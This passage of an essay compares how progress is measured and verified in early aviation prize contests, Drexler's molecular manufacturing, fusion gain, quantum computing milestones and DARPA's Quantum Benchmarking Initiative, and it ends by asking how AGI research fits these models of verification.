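European enthusiasts offered prizes for small steps. In November 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont won 1,500 francs in Paris for flying more than 100 metres, and in January 1908 Henri Farman won 50,000 francs for flying a one-kilometre circuit. The Wrights had already flown 24 miles in 1905. Their friend Octave Chanute, an engineer, urged them to enter such contests, which would have made their lead obvious, but they refused.

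The prizes rewarded distance, and a pilot could fly a fair distance in calm air without solving the problem of control, which the Wrights considered most important. Farman's machine had no way to tilt its wings into a turn, so he won his prize by skidding around the course almost flat. When Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans in August 1908, he banked and circled easily, and French pilots saw at once how far behind they were.

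Yet the prizes also kept several builders working, spending and learning from one another. They caught up quickly after Wilbur showed them what they were missing. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909 and won £1,000 from the Daily Mail. The Wrights were right that a public flight would help their competitors, but they lost years of flying by avoiding one.

A series of small AI benchmarks could likewise keep many teams busy and improving while they all neglected an ability the tests didn't require, such as learning from a few examples.

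### Nanotechnology's change of aim

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman offered $1,000 to the first person to build a working electric motor no more than 1/64 of an inch on each side. He hoped the prize would lead to new ways of making tiny things. The engineer William McLellan won it the following year. His motor met every condition, but he had built it by hand under a microscope, using ordinary tools and no new methods.

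K. Eric Drexler turned Feynman's general idea into a programme. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he proposed molecular machines that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and build products from them, much as a factory robot places parts. He called this molecular manufacturing, and in *Nanosystems* (1992) he supported it with detailed calculations. But he expected it to take decades, and many of his components existed only as computer models, so he had little to demonstrate to funders.

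In 1989 physicists at IBM used the fine tip of a microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. The picture became famous because anyone could see that people had moved single atoms. Its implications for molecular manufacturing were much less clear, since the atoms were only resting on a very cold metal surface, and a useful product would need strong bonds between its atoms.

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 and proposed about $500 million for its first year. Federal agencies have since spent more than $40 billion under it. They defined nanotechnology mainly by size, as work on structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which included much existing chemistry, materials science and electronics. Researchers in those fields could promise better coatings, catalysts and sensors within a few years. Most of the money went to such work,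 and very little to Drexler's programme.

Drexler and his supporters think that work with visible short-term results took over the name "nanotechnology" and its budget. The law that Congress passed in 2003 to authorise the initiative provides some evidence for this. An earlier draft called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final version replaced it with a study of "molecular self-assembly", which many chemists were already working on.

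But many scientists thought Drexler's aim was unsound, which would be a good reason not to fund it. The best known was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize. He argued in 2001 that a machine building things atom by atom would need several tiny fingers to control the atoms around each reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

Drexler replied he had never proposed such fingers. He pointed out that every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins according to instructions. In an exchange that Chemical & Engineering News published in December 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or computer chips. He asked what chemistry Drexler would use instead. Drexler said his machines would work without water, by pushing molecules together mechanically.

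Neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment that could settle whether molecular assemblers were possible. Smalley seems to have attacked a design that Drexler had not proposed, but Drexler still had to show that his own would work. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems might perform. It recommended funding researchers who could connect the theory to experimental demonstrations. That was reasonable advice, but Drexler needed funding to produce a demonstration in the first place.

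Researchers who adopted the term AGI complained, much as Drexler did, that narrow and profitable work had replaced their field's original goal. In AI, though, work on translation and text prediction led to the most general systems so far, while nanotechnology's coatings and catalysts have not led to molecular manufacturing. Chemists have since made molecular machines and designed new proteins, but nobody has built anything close to a general-purpose molecular factory. So when money moves to short-term work, the original goal may still benefit, but it is hard to know in advance whether it will.

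### Fusion's agreed scale

Nearly all fusion researchers accept gain as a measure of progress. Gain is the energy a fusion reaction releases divided by the energy delivered to the fuel, so a gain of 1 means as much energy came out as went in. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England reached about 0.67.

On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser energy at a fuel capsule, which released 3.15 megajoules, a gain of about 1.5. Newspapers around the world reported that fusion had produced more energy than it used. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, so the facility got back only about 1% of what it used, far less than a power station would need. Funders can easily account for this by asking for both ratios, and physicists agree on how to calculate each one.

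The facility's best result jumped from about 0.17 megajoules at the start of 2021 to 1.3 that August. The fuel had become hot enough for the reaction's own heat to cause more fusion, so modest improvements in the lasers and capsules greatly increased the output. Goertzel and Wigmore predicted this kind of jump for AGI. Unlike AGI researchers, though, the physicists knew roughly where the threshold was. They could measure the fuel's temperature and pressure and see that they were getting closer, even while the energy output was still disappointing.

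The National Ignition Facility missed its original goal of reaching ignition by 2012, but the US government kept it running, mainly because scientists also use it to study nuclear weapons without testing them. In April 2025, a fusion experiment there released more than four times the energy that the lasers delivered to the target.

Even when a field agrees on a scale, someone trustworthy has to take the measurements. In January 1958 British scientists announced that the ZETA machine had probably produced fusion, then withdrew the claim within months because the particles they had detected came from another process. Ten years later, Soviet physicists reported surprisingly high temperatures in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak, and many Western scientists doubted them. In 1969 a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow, measured the temperature and confirmed the result. This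 outside measurement changed the field's direction far more than the Soviet announcement had, and laboratories in several countries soon began building tokamaks.

The US Department of Energy now pays some fusion companies by milestone. In May 2023 it chose eight companies to share $46 million for the first 18 months of a programme that could run five years. Each company agrees on its milestones with the department and pays for the work up front. The department pays its share only after experts confirm that the company has met a milestone. Many of the early milestones were designs and technical plans rather than working machines.

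By June 2024 the eight companies had raised more than $350 million from private investors since their selection. Some would surely have raised money anyway, so we can't credit the programme with all of it. In September 2025 the department paid one of them, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, $8 million after verifying a test of its magnets. The company had raised almost $3 billion by then, so the official confirmation was probably worth more to it than the payment.

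### Two disputed quantum milestones

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 and can be linked to make some calculations much faster. In October 2019 Google reported that its 53-qubit Sycamore chip had completed a task in 200 seconds that would take the best supercomputer 10,000 years.

The task had no practical use. The chip ran a random series of operations and produced strings of zeros and ones. According to quantum theory, some strings should come up more often than others, and Google scored the chip by how strongly its output favoured them.

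IBM responded within days that a supercomputer could do Sycamore's calculation in two and a half days if it made better use of its disk storage. In 2022 researchers in China did a comparable calculation in about 15 hours with 512 graphics chips. In 2024 another team used about 1,400 graphics chips and was faster than Sycamore. Other researchers found that a program that needed much less computation could earn part of the score without reproducing what Sycamore did.

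Sycamore had worked as Google described, but Google had underestimated how well ordinary computers could do. Only people trying to beat that estimate could test it. Goertzel and Wigmore expected the same of tests for AGI.

In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, which it called the first chip to use topological qubits. These should make far fewer errors than other qubits, but they depend on unusual states of matter called Majorana zero modes, and physicists disagreed about whether the chip had them. Nature published a paper by Microsoft's researchers the same day, but the journal's editors noted in the review file that the results were not evidence that the devices contained these modes. The physicist Henry Legg argued that Microsoft's method of looking for them could give false positives. Microsoft answered that it had newer data, but many physicists remained unconvinced.

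Researchers had reason to be cautious, because in 2021 another Microsoft-backed group retracted a 2018 Nature paper that claimed strong evidence for Majorana modes. An investor who read only the 2025 announcement would not have known that specialists disagreed about its central claim.

### Checking the whole plan

DARPA now examines a company's entire plan for building a quantum computer instead of relying on single results. It started the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in 2024 to find out whether anyone can build a useful machine by 2033. A machine counts as useful if its calculations are worth more than the machine costs. The value of a calculation is partly a guess, but a buyer would have to make the same comparison.

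DARPA divides the work into three stages. In Stage A, a company can receive up to $1 million to describe a machine that it could plausibly build soon. In Stage B, it can receive up to $15 million to write a research plan, list what might go wrong, and identify prototypes that would reduce those risks. In Stage C, it can receive up to $300 million while a government team tests whether the machine can be built and would work. DARPA can therefore spend much less on a plan that fails on paper than on one that reaches Stage C.

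DARPA had evaluated more than 20 organisations by October 2026, when six were in the final stage, seven in Stage B and two in Stage A. Its *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026) also invited companies it had not yet funded to enter Stage A, so a team with a new approach could still join.

Edwards (2026) reports in *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage* that DARPA's team will test several generations of IonQ's computers through 2029 and compare them with the company's technical plan. The agreement is worth up to $300 million, but most of it depends on later government budgets. IBM (2026) says independent experts will examine its hardware, engineering and overall design.

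DARPA judges each approach in the initiative separately rather than running a race. It accepts that several companies, one or none may succeed, though it thinks at least one probably will by 2033. Companies therefore face less pressure to beat a competitor's latest score. They can also explain their plans to the government team without publishing them, much as bidders could in 1907.

Companies still use the result to advertise. IonQ's chief executive called its selection "a significant vote of confidence". But *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the programme's managing director, Micah Stoutimore, as saying that Stage C is where "we begin moving from plans to proof". Microsoft's topological design reached Stage C through an earlier pilot programme, whose last phase had the same technical goals, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection*. Its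 place in Stage C shows that DARPA considers the design worth testing. An investor could easily take that as proof that the design works, but it doesn't settle the argument about Majorana modes.

DARPA can check a whole plan because researchers can use quantum theory to work out much of what a finished machine would need. For example, in 2025 the Google researcher Craig Gidney estimated that a computer with fewer than a million qubits, at a stated error rate, could break a widely used form of encryption in under a week. His 2019 estimate was 20 million qubits and eight hours. Such figures change, but an expert can compare them with a company's design and ask how the company plans to add the qubits it lacks.

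Nobody can do the same for AGI. Developers can predict fairly well how much more computing power will improve a language model's ability to predict text, but there is no accepted way to calculate how much improvement would produce general intelligence. A review team could still check parts of an AGI laboratory's plan, such as whether its data and computing budget are realistic, whether its small experiments support its larger claims, and what result would make the laboratory give up. This would help an investor in a laboratory that has released nothing.

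### Where AGI research fits

An AGI company can let outsiders test a model while keeping most of the method secret, which was harder for the Wrights. Anyone who watched their machine closely could see how the wings moved, but a person can use a language model for months without learning how its developers trained it. Competitors still benefit, because they learn that the result is possible and can train their own models on the model's answers. Outsiders can sometimes look further inside a company, as METR did at Anthropic.

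| | Aviation, 1909 | Molecular manufacturing | Fusion | Quantum computing | AGI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an agreed scale of progress? | Yes: speed, distance and time in the air | No | Yes: energy out divided by energy in | Partly: error rates and numbers of qubits | No: researchers disagree about both definitions and tests |
| Can a result be faked or gamed? | Hard to do in a timed trial | Yes: old methods can win, as with Feynman's motor | Hard to do for long, but "energy in" may leave out the power supply | Yes: the comparison may be too easy, or the measurement wrong | Yes: developers can choose the demonstration, see the questions early or publish only the best score |
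| Does showing it give the idea away? | Yes | Mostly, since the designs are public | Only partly: the machines are hard to copy | Not much, if only reviewers see the plan | Partly: the method stays hidden, but rivals can learn from the answers |
| Who verifies it? | Army officers with stopwatches | Nobody yet, as there is no machine to test | Other physicists, and experts working for the US government | Rival researchers and DARPA's team | Benchmark organisers and a few outside evaluators, often with limited access |
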